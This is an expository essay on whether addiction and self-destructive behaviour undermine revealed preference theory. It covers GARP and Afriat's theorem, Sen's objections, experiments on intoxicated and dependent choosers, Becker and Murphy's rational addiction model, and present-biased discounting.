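# Addiction and self-destructive behaviour as evidence against revealed preference

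## Revealed preference and the challenge from addiction

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choice of one option when another was available. If someone orders tea in a café that sells coffee at the same price, an economist using this method infers, without asking, that the person prefers tea to coffee. Economists have used the method since the late 1930s to predict what people will buy and to judge whether a policy leaves them better off. Designers of AI systems make a similar inference when they train a system on what people click, watch or buy.

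Addiction is an awkward case for revealed preference. A person who smokes a pack a day chooses cigarettes over the alternatives several thousand times a year. On the ordinary reading, these choices show that the person wants cigarettes very much. But the same person may have tried repeatedly to quit and may sincerely wish never to have started. How serious this problem is depends on the definition of "revealed preference", and economists have used the term in several ways.

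### From Samuelson to Afriat

Until the early twentieth century, most economists explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them. Nobody could measure that pleasure, so the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that economists should use only rankings, which show that a person prefers A to B but not by how much. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson complained that even the theory of rankings kept traces of the old psychology. Explaining behaviour by utility, the supposed quantity of satisfaction, had become circular, because people were said to choose what gave them the most utility, and the only evidence that it did was that they chose it. Samuelson proposed to start again, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006), and to define preference by choice.

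Choices form a preference ordering only if the ranking behind them is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. It is transitive if a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. People's rankings can lack both properties. Someone may be unable to say, for example, whether the death of one close friend would be worse than the death of two acquaintances.

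The best-known failure of transitivity in this area comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, and it looks much like addiction. A person wears a device with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week they may leave the dial alone or advance it one step, but they can never turn it back. They receive $10,000 for each advance, which adds a negligible amount of pain. Each step looks worth taking, yet the person may end at a setting so painful that they would gladly give up all the money to return to 0. Their preferences are intransitive because they prefer every setting to the one before it but prefer the first to the last. The choice to smoke one more cigarette has roughly this structure, with a smaller reward for each step.

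Samuelson's own test, the weak axiom, compares options in pairs. If a person picks X over Y on one occasion, they must not pick Y over X on another when both are available. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom in 1950 enough to recover everything the theory of rankings implied about demand, and that Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases. The revealed preference programme had therefore produced a way to construct utility, the concept it had set out to abolish.

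The test economists now mostly use is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Suppose a chain of purchases leads from bundle A to bundle B, and at each step the shopper bought one bundle when they could have afforded the next. The shopper violates GARP if they ever buy B at prices where A would have cost less. Afriat's theorem shows that a finite list of prices and purchases satisfies GARP exactly when there is a utility function, on which more is always better, that every purchase maximises within its budget.

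### A shopper who breaks the rule

Suppose there are two goods, sandwiches and beers, with a bundle written as (sandwiches, beers). In week one a sandwich costs 2 and a beer costs 1. In week two the prices are reversed.

| | Cost of (3, 2) | Cost of (1, 4) | The shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week one, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 6 | (3, 2) |
| Week two, prices (1, 2) | 7 | 9 | (1, 4) |

In week one the shopper paid 8 for (3, 2) when (1, 4) cost 6. The shopper could have bought (1, 4) and spent the remaining 2 on more food or drink, so the purchase reveals a strict preference for (3, 2). In week two the shopper paid 9 for (1, 4) when (3, 2) cost 7, which reveals the opposite preference.

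Afriat's method expresses the contradiction as inequalities. Let u(3, 2) and u(1, 4) be the utilities of the two bundles, and let the positive numbers a and b be the value to the shopper of one unit of money in week one and week two. If the week-one purchase was the best available, the cheaper bundle's utility must be lower by at least the value of the money saved: u(1, 4) ≤ u(3, 2) − 2a. The same reasoning for week two gives u(3, 2) ≤ u(1, 4) − 2b. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2a − 2b, which is impossible, so no utility function fits this shopper's choices.

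Nothing in the example involves addiction. Perhaps friends came round in week two, or the shopper misread a price or changed their mind; the test assumes that one preference ordering held throughout. Ordinary people often fail it. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) had 33 people choose among lotteries on 108 different budgets in a brain scanner. None of them satisfied GARP. The median participant committed 59 violations, compared with about 4,569 for simulated shoppers who chose at random. On Afriat's index of severity, where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is the worst possible score, the median was 0.04 for participants and 0.52 for the simulated shoppers. Some violations are therefore normal, but gross inconsistency is not, so tests on people who drink, smoke or use drugs mean little without a comparison group.

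Satisfying the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) also proves less than it seems to. Someone who spends every penny on whisky, whatever it costs, satisfies GARP, because the utility function "number of bottles" fits all their purchases. The same person might have spent the morning in tears about their drinking. Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits purchases that satisfy GARP, but not that the person would recognise that function as a description of what they care about.

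### Three claims under one name

Some economists use revealed preference as a definition of preference. On this view, to say that someone prefers X to Y is only to say that they would choose X in some circumstances where Y is available. Preferences are patterns in behaviour, not mental states. Defenders find this attractive because it keeps economics out of disputes about psychology. Beck replies that economists can get the same benefit with fewer drawbacks by treating preferences as mental states and identifying them by their causal role, without committing to any account of the underlying psychological mechanisms.

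The definition also has trouble with choices based on false beliefs. Beck borrows the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam prefers wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. And if preferences simply are choices, they cannot explain choices. "She chose the vegetarian dish because she prefers it" would mean "she chose it because she chose it". The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000) concluded in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that the notion was unclear and that economists should abandon it.

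A more modest claim is that choice is evidence of preference, where preference is something in the person's mind. Hardly anyone would deny this. The contested version is that economists should use choices as their only evidence, leaving out what people report about themselves and what psychologists measure. Even under the modest claim, inferring a preference from a choice requires a view about the person's beliefs. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) gives the example of a bettor who accepts worse odds to bet that a coin will break its recent run. It is far more plausible that the bettor likes money and wrongly thinks the other side is "due" than that they have a taste for betting on change.

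The boldest claim is that satisfying a person's revealed preferences improves that person's welfare. According to the economists Dalton and Ghosal, standard welfare economics assumes that the preferences it infers from choices are the same as those that represent the person's best interests. Part of the claim's appeal is moral. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020) points out that economists who defer to choice show a certain humility about other people's interests, because they do not substitute their own view of a good life for the chooser's. Anyone who gives up the welfare claim because of addiction has to find another way to keep that humility.

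These claims are easy to confuse. Under the definition, "she prefers smoking" only summarises her purchases. An economist who moves from this to the welfare claim, that a tobacco tax harms her by frustrating what she prefers, has changed the meaning of "prefers".

### Sen's objection

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, argued against inferring people's preferences from their choices. People act from many motives, and an observer who sees only a choice cannot tell whether it reflects a preference or another motive. For example, a dinner guest might take nothing when only one apple is left in the bowl, but take the apple if there were also an orange. Read literally, these choices imply that the guest prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. The guest likes apples in both cases, but declines the last piece of fruit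 out of politeness.

The observer cannot fix this within the theory. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, revealed preference theorists define consistency as a property of choices alone, without reference to motive, but the guest's conduct makes sense only when we know the motive. Someone who has given up drinking and stays at a party until the wine comes out, then goes home, breaks the same rule for an even better reason.

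Sen also concluded, as *Preference, Deliberation and Satisfaction* (2006) summarises, that preference in the sense revealed by choice may differ from preference in the sense that makes its satisfaction good for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalises the point. People choose partly out of concern for others, for justice or for tradition, so no single concept of preference can closely track both choice and the chooser's own welfare.

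People mostly stand by politeness and duty as motives, and the guest would happily defend leaving the apple. But many people who act on a craving would rather not have it. Addiction therefore extends Sen's objection to cases where choosers themselves may dispute the observer's interpretation of their preferences.

### What counts as addiction, and as self-harm

Clinicians usually recognise addiction when a person craves a substance or activity, has tried and failed to cut down or stop, and continues despite harm to health, work or relationships. Heavy use or physical dependence alone is not enough. A patient who takes opioids for pain after surgery, for example, may have withdrawal symptoms when the prescription ends but never crave the drug. Craving matters for revealed preference because it may be a motive distinct from preference. Failed attempts to stop are behaviour that suggests a preference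 against use, and the continuing harm casts doubt on the claim that people's choices reflect their welfare.

Self-harm means intentionally injuring or poisoning oneself, whatever the purpose. The term covers acts by people who do not want to die and acts in a suicidal crisis, and the reasons people give for them vary widely.

### The challenge, premise by premise

Stated with its premises in the open, the argument from addiction runs like this:

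1. If a person chooses one option when another is available, the person prefers it, and is better off for getting it.
2. An addicted person who uses is making a choice, and not using was available.
3. Many addicted people also try to stop, and regret having used.
4. Those attempts and regrets are a better guide to what the person prefers, or to what is good for them, than the using is.

Premises 2 to 4 together contradict premise 1, so we must reject at least one of the four. The challenge from addiction is that we should reject premise 1.

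A defender of revealed preference can deny that addicted people choose to use. If craving compels them, their use reveals no preference. This defence protects the theory but narrows its scope, because an economist would have to set aside a large part of the market for alcohol and tobacco before drawing any conclusions about what buyers want. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, proposes an intermediate position, that use is a choice but frequently a mistaken one.

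The premise about attempts to stop is harder to reject, because entering a clinic or pouring a bottle down the sink is also behaviour, and it takes some sacrifice. Even an economist who dismisses regret as mere talk and trusts only behaviour would therefore find evidence on both sides in people's choices.

Most of the disagreement is over the last premise, that a person's regret in the morning should have authority over their choice to drink the night before. A hangover can distort judgment too. An economist who keeps the definition can say that the person preferred whisky at ten in the evening and sobriety at eight in the morning. This is coherent and leaves the definition intact, but it doesn't help a doctor or legislator who needs to know which preference to serve. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption about what counts as a person's goal or mistake, which behaviour alone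 cannot supply.

So the argument from addiction barely affects the definition. Choice still counts as evidence, though it is no longer conclusive. The argument seriously threatens the welfare claim, and self-harm is an even stronger objection to it because the injury is part of what the person intends.

### What would follow if the challenge succeeds

People who cite addiction against revealed preference tend to draw one of three conclusions, often without noticing that the other two are different.

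One version of the challenge is that addictive behaviour fits no preference ordering. GARP can test this claim about consistency, but only once the options are defined. Beck discusses an example of Thoma's in which a person drinks coffee one day and tea the next, to stay calm for a meeting. The choices conflict if the options are "coffee" and "tea", but not if one of them is "tea before a meeting". An economist can likewise redescribe a cigarette as "a cigarette after a bad day". With enough redescription, every possible history of choices is consistent, so consistency is no longer informative.

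Another conclusion is that the behaviour fits a preference ordering, but not one that the person values. The whisky buyer is the clearest example. A consistency test is irrelevant here. Anyone who draws this conclusion needs to find evidence of what the person does value and justify why it should count for more than their choices.

The most radical conclusion is that there is no single preference ordering to find. Many behavioural economists treat odd choices as errors and try to reconstruct the coherent preferences underneath. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this procedure and objects to its picture of a rational agent inside the psychological one. A 1986 result by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives a formal reason to take the worry seriously. It concerns a person who ranks options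 separately by several aspects, such as relief, health and money. Even if each ranking is complete and transitive, no rule that meets four plausible conditions is guaranteed to combine them into a complete and transitive overall ranking. On this view, an addicted person may know exactly what would bring relief and what would be healthy, yet there may be no further fact about which they want more.

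Only the claim that the behaviour fits no ordering can be checked against prices and purchases alone.

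## Whether addictive choices fit a consistent ordering

To show that addictive behaviour fits no preference ordering, a researcher needs people who drink, smoke or use drugs, a series of choices from overlapping budgets, and a comparison group. Few studies have all of these. Researchers have run proper consistency tests on people who were drunk but not necessarily dependent on alcohol. Studies of dependent people have mostly measured other things, such as how purchases respond to price or how reliably someone picks the better of two gambles.

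### Choosing while drunk

Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar…*, ran experiments at a bar and compared people's choices with their blood alcohol levels. People well above the legal driving limit satisfied GARP about as often as sober people did, and did about as well on the independence axiom, a further requirement for choices among gambles. The axiom implies that someone who prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45 should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45, because the second pair offers a 25% chance of getting the original options and otherwise nothing.

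The people at the bar had decided for themselves how much to drink, though. If those who keep a clear head tend to drink more, the comparison hides some of alcohol's effect. Davis-Stober, McCarthy and colleagues (2018), in *Is Cognitive Impairment Related to Violations of Rationality?*, avoided this problem by testing the same people with and without an intoxicating dose in a laboratory. Their question was whether alcohol produces intransitive choices, and there was a specific reason to expect that it might. A person who finds it hard to think may fall back on a shortcut, such as "take the bigger prize, but if the prizes are about the same, take the better odds". Consider three lotteries:

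- A: a 40% chance of $10.00
- B: a 45% chance of $9.50
- C: a 50% chance of $9.00

Someone who ignores differences in prize of less than 75 cents picks B over A and C over B, both times for the better odds. But they pick A over C, because those prizes differ by a dollar. Their choices form a cycle, much like those of the person with the pain dial.

Alcohol played no major role in whether participants violated transitivity, though for a minority it changed how they perceived lotteries with similar features or chose between them. The analysis also separated people with stable preferences who sometimes make mistakes from people whose preferences vary, which matters because a mistake and a change in preference can look identical in a list of choices.

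Hunger also doesn't seem to affect consistency. In *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* (2018), participants divided tokens between two lotteries, and neither the hunger condition nor their own hunger ratings significantly affected how badly they violated GARP.

Drinking can still change preferences. In another bar experiment, Burghart and colleagues found that women were more cautious than men about risk when sober but grew more tolerant of it as they drank, while men's attitudes did not change. *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol* (2015) reports some evidence of the opposite effect in women, from a laboratory experiment in which the control group drank a placebo. The effect on risk is therefore unsettled. The laboratory experiment found a clearer effect on patience, as participants with more alcohol in their blood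 demanded substantially more money to wait for a payment.

The bar experiments are therefore compatible with a person preferring whisky at ten in the evening and sobriety at eight in the morning. The evening choices and the morning choices could each pass GARP, and only pooling them would reveal a violation.

It is also risky to generalise from lotteries to alcohol, because a person who is perfectly consistent about lotteries might still buy alcohol erratically. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, scored 1,055 Chinese supermarket customers for consistency twice, once on two years of meat and vegetable purchases and once on 22 decisions about how to split tokens between two risky accounts. The two scores were uncorrelated. Scores on different experimental tasks correlated moderately with one another, so the tasks measure something, but it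 doesn't seem to carry over to shopping.

### Smokers and people dependent on opioids

Researchers in Uruguay showed 97 current smokers pairs of cigarette packages with different warnings and background colours, and asked which package held the cigarettes less risky to their health. Over 12 choices, with repugnant images in view, the smokers' answers were transitive and did not depend on which other packages were on offer. For 65% of them, eye-tracking data fitted a simple strategy of ranking by one feature first, and these participants smoked more cigarettes a day than the rest. But the smokers were judging risk rather than saying which package they wanted, and someone who ranks cigarettes consistently by risk can still make inconsistent choices about smoking. The experiment also included only smokers, so its results cannot be used to compare them with other people.

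The best evidence on drug choices by people who are certainly dependent comes from purchase tasks. In *A Behavioral Economic Analysis of Polydrug Abuse in Heroin Addicts*, Petry and Bickel (1999) gave imitation money to 40 patients in treatment for opioid abuse and dependence, who had been dependent on heroin for ten years on average. The patients were asked to imagine that they were not in treatment and had $30 to spend on drugs that day, with no saving or reselling. Heroin cost $3, $6, $11 or $35 a bag, while Valium (a sedative), cocaine, marijuana and alcohol stayed at local street prices.

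The patients bought over eight bags of heroin on average at $3 a bag, just under five at $6 and two at $11. Nobody could afford a bag at $35. Elasticity is roughly the percentage change in purchases for each 1% rise in price. It was −0.86 between $3 and $6, where purchases fell a little less than in proportion to the price rise, and −1.26 between $6 and $11, where they fell more than in proportion. As heroin became more expensive, average purchases of Valium, at $1 a pill, rose from less than one pill to ten. About half of the patients used Valium as a substitute for heroin.

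These are hypothetical purchases by people in treatment, but they look like ordinary demand. The experiment's design makes it almost impossible to test whether the patients' choices fit a consistent ordering. Only the price of heroin changed, so each budget at a higher price lay entirely inside the budget at a lower one. A patient who spent the whole $30 and bought some heroin whenever a bag was affordable could not have violated GARP, whatever else they bought, because the basket they chose at $3 was unaffordable at any higher price. In a follow-up with 18 patients, Petry and Bickel varied the prices of heroin and Valium together. Those budgets cross, so a GARP test on them would be informative, but Petry and Bickel used them to measure substitution.

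*Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards* (Hogarth and Field, 2020) describes other laboratory tasks, in which people who use a drug choose repeatedly between it and money or food. The share of trials on which they pick the drug measures its relative value to them. Sometimes they choose only points or pictures. The measure assumes some inconsistency. Under strict revealed preference, a person who picks the cigarette on 60 trials and the chocolate on 40 is either indifferent between them or contradicting themselves. Psychologists instead treat choice as noisy, meaning that people usually pick what they value more but pick the other option more often when the values are close. On this view, dependence might leave someone's ordering intact but make their choices follow it less reliably.

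### Noisier choices after years of use

Ruiz, Paskewitz and Baskin-Sommers (2026) found a pattern of that kind in an experiment with 137 adults recruited in Connecticut, reported in *The relationship between regular substance use and cost comparisons*. For each participant, they counted the years of using each substance, including alcohol and nicotine, at least three times a week, and added the counts together. About three quarters of the participants had at least one period of such regular use.

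On each of 200 trials, participants chose between a black card and a white card, each showing a possible loss of $1 to $5. One card was more likely to lose than the other, and participants had to learn which. For 100 trials the odds stayed fixed at 75% and 25%. For the other 100 they were 80% and 20%, and the cards swapped odds every 25 trials.

Ruiz and colleagues found that people with more years of use were less likely to repeat a choice that had just avoided a loss. These participants also switched more when the odds were fixed, which is when switching makes least sense. The researchers had expected them to keep choosing cards that had just lost them money, but found no sign of this.

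To locate the source of the switching, the researchers fitted a model of learning and choice to each person's decisions. One of its parameters, the inverse temperature β, measures how closely choices follow learned values. In the standard form of such models, the probability of picking card A over card B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

where V is the value the person has learned to expect from a card. If A is better by one unit, a person with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time, and a person with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. At β = 0 they might as well toss a coin. More years of regular use went with a lower β (a regression coefficient of −0.307, p = 0.017). There was no significant link with how fast people updated their beliefs or how much they minded losses. The result on repeating choices held when the researchers controlled for working memory, attention and impulsivity.

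Studies of diagnosed patients have similar findings. Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022) report in *Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder* that, at the start of the study, 83 people seeking treatment for substance use disorders selected actions less precisely than 48 healthy controls. *Computational analysis of probabilistic reversal learning deficits in male subjects* (2022) found that men with alcohol use disorder repeated winning choices less often than other men.

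There is fair evidence that long or heavy use goes with noisier choice, but noisier choice does not establish that a person has no ordering. A low β describes a person who values the better card more but fails to pick it reliably, and the formula assumes that the two values exist. The tasks also involved learning from money or points, so a participant could switch cards because they had misread the odds, even if what they wanted had not changed. It is unclear from these comparisons whether drug use made people's choices noisier or people with noisier choices were more likely to use drugs. Ruiz and colleagues did not separate current from past use, and years of regular use is a measure of severity, not a diagnosis of dependence.

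### Becker and Murphy's rational addiction

These experiments all assume that a person's preferences stay fixed while the choices are made. For drugs this is a poor assumption over any long period, because last month's use changes what a dose does today. On an ordinary consistency test, a smoker whose habit is growing can look like someone whose tastes keep changing. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) showed that the same smoker could have one unchanging set of preferences, provided those preferences cover past use as well as current use.

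In their model, a person's utility at any moment depends on three quantities: the drug they are using (c), everything else they consume (y), and a stock of past use (S). With a harmful drug, a larger stock lowers utility and may lower earnings too. The person discounts the future at a rate σ, and lifetime utility is

∫ e^(−σt) u(y(t), c(t), S(t)) dt

The person chooses the whole future path of c and y that maximizes this total within their lifetime budget, knowing how the drug will affect them.

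The stock builds with use and decays by itself. If δ is the rate of decay, then

change in S = c − δS

Becker and Murphy also let people spend money to wear the stock down faster. A version with daily steps is easier to follow. Suppose half the stock disappears each day and a person starts smoking 20 cigarettes a day. The stock goes from 0 to 20, then 30, then 35, and levels off at 40, where the daily decay equals the daily smoking. If they then quit, the stock falls to 20, 10 and 5 over the next three days.

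Past use has two opposite effects on present demand. It makes the next dose more valuable, because a smoker with a large stock gets more from a cigarette than a beginner does, relative to going without. But it also makes the next dose more costly. The full price of a cigarette is its price in the shop plus the money value of the future harm it does, and that harm grows as the stock grows. Let k measure how much an extra unit of stock raises the value of the next dose, and m how quickly the harm mounts up. With a quadratic utility function, past use raises present use when

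(σ + 2δ)k > m

Becker and Murphy call a drug potentially addictive for a person if using more now leads that person to use more later. In their model, this happens when (σ + 2δ)k > m, where σ is the person's impatience, δ is how fast the effects of past use decay, k is how much past use increases the reward from using now, and m is how quickly the harm grows with past use. Suppose k and m are both 1 and δ is 0.3. The left side is 0.7 for a patient person with σ = 0.1 and 1.1 for an impatient person with σ = 0.5, so the drug is addictive only for the impatient person, even though it is equally rewarding and harmful to both. Faster decay has the same effect as impatience, because the harm from today's dose doesn't last as long.

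The definition is broad enough to cover jogging, religion and music, for which the stock of past use is a benefit. It does not include the craving or failed attempts to stop that clinicians look for.

### Tipping points, quitting and bingeing

When the link between past and present use is strong enough, a steady level of use becomes a tipping point. A person slightly above it uses more and more, perhaps until they reach a higher, stable level, while a person slightly below it gradually stops. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke just a little. In their model, a temporary event can also cause a lasting addiction. A soldier under great stress in Vietnam might use heroin for a year and build up enough past use to keep him using after he comes home, though he would never have started in peacetime. Most veterans who had been addicted to drugs stopped on their return, but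 many did not.

Quitting "cold turkey" is an extreme case of the same process. In a strong addiction, a dose today is worth most when many more will follow it. Once a person's circumstances change enough that they will soon be using little, today's dose loses most of its value, so the best plan is to go from heavy use to none without tapering off. Becker and Murphy conclude that weak will isn't needed to explain stopping abruptly, since the person accepts a large loss now for a larger gain later.

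Bingeing requires a second stock. In their example of overeating, one stock is weight, which makes further eating less attractive and fades slowly. The other is "eating capital", a sort of appetite that grows with eating, prompts more of it, and fades quickly. When a thin person starts to overeat, appetite builds quickly and eating accelerates. As weight catches up, eating begins to fall. Appetite then fades, which keeps eating low even while weight is coming down. Once weight is low enough, eating picks up and the cycle starts again, with the person following one plan throughout.

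This shows that behaviour which looks chaotic can fit a stable ordering, but not that real binges arise this way. A modeller who assumes two unobserved stocks and can freely choose how each one fades can produce a great many patterns.

### Do people respond to tomorrow's prices?

The model's predictions about prices are easier to test. Because present and future doses make each other more valuable, a permanent price rise should cut use more than a temporary one, and the effect should grow as the stock of past consumption runs down. People should also cut down before an expected price rise, since a habit is less worth maintaining when it is about to become more expensive.

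Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that a permanent 10% rise in the price of cigarettes eventually cuts smoking by about 6%. They also cite research in which even small changes in liquor taxes had a large effect on deaths from cirrhosis, so either heavy drinkers respond to price or price affects how many people become heavy drinkers. In the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, cigarette consumption per person fell by an estimated 34%, which Becker and Murphy take as proof that most smokers considered the future.

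Buying less of a drug when its price rises is not evidence of planning, because a person with $30 will buy fewer bags at $11 than at $3 even if they never think beyond tonight. The fall in smoking is better evidence that many people consider the future, but it is a change across the population as a whole. Becker and Murphy themselves accept that those who kept smoking may have been more short-sighted than those who quit.

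The response to expected prices is the more informative test, because a fully short-sighted person would not react to next year's price. *I'll never forget my first cigarette* (Demuynck and Verriest, 2012) reviews the attempts to find this response. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy started this line of work in 1994 by estimating how cigarette purchases depend on past and future consumption as well as on price. Later economists applied the method to alcohol, cocaine, caffeine, gambling and the cinema, and their results nearly always matched the predictions.

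Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showed in 2004 that the usual test for rational addiction tends to find it wherever consumption in a whole market moves smoothly from year to year. By this measure, milk was more addictive than cigarettes. Many studies of rational addiction also implied absurd discount rates, some of them negative, as if people cared more about the distant future than about today. Even a real response to future prices would not establish rational addiction, because Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi's rival model, in which smokers look ahead but give extra weight to the present, also predicts one.

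### Testing smokers' purchases with habit allowed for

The milk problem arises partly because economists had to assume a particular equation for demand. Demuynck and Verriest avoided assuming one by extending Afriat's inequalities to cover habit. Under these inequalities, a household's utility in one quarter can exceed its utility in another by no more than the difference in its purchases and its stock of past smoking, both valued at suitable prices. The price on the stock is negative because the stock does harm. The household passes the test if some set of utilities and prices satisfies all the inequalities. Demuynck and Verriest searched for such a set by computer, trying several discount factors and decay rates from 0.7 to 1 a quarter.

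They applied this to the spending of 671 Spanish households on 14 kinds of goods. Each household had bought tobacco in eight consecutive quarters between 1985 and 1997. For comparison, they simulated 1,000 random shoppers for each household. Subtracting the random shoppers' pass rate from the households' gives a score for how much a model explains.

| Model of the household | Households that pass | Random shoppers that pass | Difference (points) |
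|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GARP, each quarter's budget separate | 92% | 91% | +1 |
| Lifetime planning, no habit | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Lifetime planning, habit lasting one quarter | 26% | 23% | +3 |
| Lifetime planning, habit lasting two quarters | 94% | 96% | −2 |
| Becker and Murphy's stock of past use | 53% | 38% | +15 |
| The same, with limits on borrowing | 87% | 79% | +8 |

The top row comes closest to a direct test of whether smokers' purchases satisfy GARP. About 92% of these households satisfied it, but so did 91% of random shoppers. The test had little power to detect violations because there were only eight observations and the budgets seldom crossed. The 92% figure therefore gives little support to either defenders or critics of revealed preference.

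Becker and Murphy's model fits best. It explains the purchases of about half of the households, clearly better than chance, while a model of planning without habit fails for almost all of them. Allowing for past use therefore makes smokers' spending look more consistent, as the theory implies. When Demuynck and Verriest treated alcohol as a second addictive good, the score for the 137 households that bought both tobacco and alcohol every quarter was about the same, at 17 points.

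Fifteen points is a modest gain, though, and 47% of households still failed the model when they could borrow freely. The data also omit most of what distinguishes addiction. They record what a household bought, not who smoked it, and people did not have to be dependent on tobacco to be included in the survey. A smoker who threw away a packet every Monday and bought another every Tuesday would look like a steady buyer over the quarter.

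### How much consistency proves

Little evidence supports the claim that addictive choices fit no ordering at all. Drunk people do about as well as sober ones on tests of consistent choice. People with long histories of substance use often choose noisily, but this is a matter of degree, and ordinary people violate GARP too. Incoherence is therefore probably a weak basis for using addiction as evidence against revealed preference.

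Consistent choices give a defender of revealed preference little support, because an agent can be consistent without reasoning. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023), worms choose food as if they were maximising utility. Passing GARP therefore doesn't show that any reasoning took place, and the whisky buyer who spends the morning in tears would pass too. Failing badly can still be informative, and researchers have used Afriat's index to measure deficits in patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe.

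Becker and Murphy's use of "rational" is similarly undemanding. They admit that it covers someone who ignores the future completely, and they ask whether such a person should be called rational. They also answer the objection that addicted people are often miserable. They argue that people may become addicted because a death or divorce has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them using. This last claim follows from the model's assumption that people are already doing the best they can, not from evidence about real drinkers.

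Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction allows one kind of regret. A smoker can wish they had a smaller stock of past use, much as a borrower can wish they had no debt. But the smoker cannot think that smoking was a mistake, given what they knew at the time. Becker and Murphy compare people who say they want to quit but cannot to single people who say they want to marry but cannot. Both will act when they find a way to make the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. On this view, failed attempts to quit are trials of different methods, such as a clinic one month and chewing gum the next.

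This is a reasonable account of some failed attempts to quit, and a person could try several clinics without contradicting it. It fits less well when the person restricts their own later choices. Someone who follows a single plan for life expects to carry it out, so they have no reason to pay to have fewer options next week. If a smoker does pay for that, the payment is evidence against the model, even if all their cigarette purchases are consistent with it.

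## Choices that reverse over time, and paying to be stopped

Becker and Murphy's smoker has no reason to restrict their own later choices, because the model uses exponential discounting. Discounting gives an outcome less weight the longer it takes to arrive, and exponential discounting multiplies that weight by the same factor for each extra period of delay. With a factor of one half, an outcome counts for 1/2 of its value if it is one period away and 1/4 if it is two periods away. Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and then flattens out. In its simplest version, an outcome d periods away has a weight of 1/(1 + d).

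Suppose a drink gives a person 6 units of pleasure straight away and causes 10 units of misery one period later. On the hyperbolic formula, the drink is worth 6 − 10/2 = 1 at the moment of choice, so the person drinks. Five periods earlier, when the pleasure was five periods away and the misery six, the drink was worth 6/6 − 10/7 = 1 − 1.43 = −0.43, so the person planned to refuse it.

| Periods before the drink | Value with exponential discounting (factor 1/2) | Value with hyperbolic discounting |
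|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | −0.43 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A drinker who discounts the future exponentially favours having the drink at every distance, though only slightly when it is far off. A drinker who discounts hyperbolically opposes it on every earlier date but favours it once it is in front of them, despite having learned nothing new about it.

Plans made under exponential discounting never reverse, because postponing the whole episode by one period multiplies the pleasure and the misery by the same factor. This can shrink the total but cannot change its sign. Only exponential discounting has this property, provided the person applies the same weights to the same delays on every date. To rule out reversals for every possible pair of outcomes, each extra period of delay must cut the weight by the same fraction, which is the definition of exponential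 discounting. Under 1/(1 + d), the weight falls by half between now and the next period, but only by a seventh between delays of five and six periods.

Impatience alone does not cause reversals. Someone with an exponential discount factor of 0.1 would accept a drink that later caused them 50 units of misery, and would have planned to all along.

Economists mostly work with a simpler formula, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised in 1968 to describe how generations care about one another and David Laibson later applied to self-control. The value of a plan is

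u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is what the person feels now, δ is an ordinary exponential factor, and β shrinks everything that lies in the future. A β below 1 is present bias. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the drink is worth 6 − 5 = 1 at the moment of choice and 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 at any time before.

### Seeing the reversal coming

A present-biased person's behaviour depends on whether they expect to change their mind. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, compare two extremes. A naive person believes that they will stick to their plans from the next period on. A sophisticated person knows exactly how biased they will be, so they predict their own later behaviour and may try to influence it. In each period of the model, a person chooses whether to use a drug or abstain. As in Becker and Murphy's model, past use makes them worse off and makes abstaining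 more painful.

One of their examples sets β at 0.5 and δ at 0.9. Using the drug is worth 8 in the first period, which stands for youth, and 1 in every later period. Anyone who used in the previous period loses 3 if they use again and 12 if they abstain, but one period of abstinence ends the addiction. A person without present bias never starts, because using once and then quitting is worth 8 − 0.9 × 12 = −2.8.

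For the naive person, the same plan is worth 8 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 12 = 2.6, so they start, intending to quit in the next period. When that period arrives, quitting means a loss of 12. Using once more and quitting afterwards seems to mean a loss of only 2 + 5.4 = 7.4, so they put off quitting. They face the same comparison in every later period and never quit.

The sophisticated person foresees that once they start, they will continue for life and lose 2 in every period. Starting is therefore worth 8 − 0.5 × 18 = −1, so they never start.

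Awareness doesn't always protect people, though. If the drug stays equally tempting for life, sophisticated people who have never used it are more likely than naive ones to become addicted. A person who is sure they will give in eventually gains little by abstaining today. Once addicted, sophisticated people are more likely to quit, because naive people keep putting it off.

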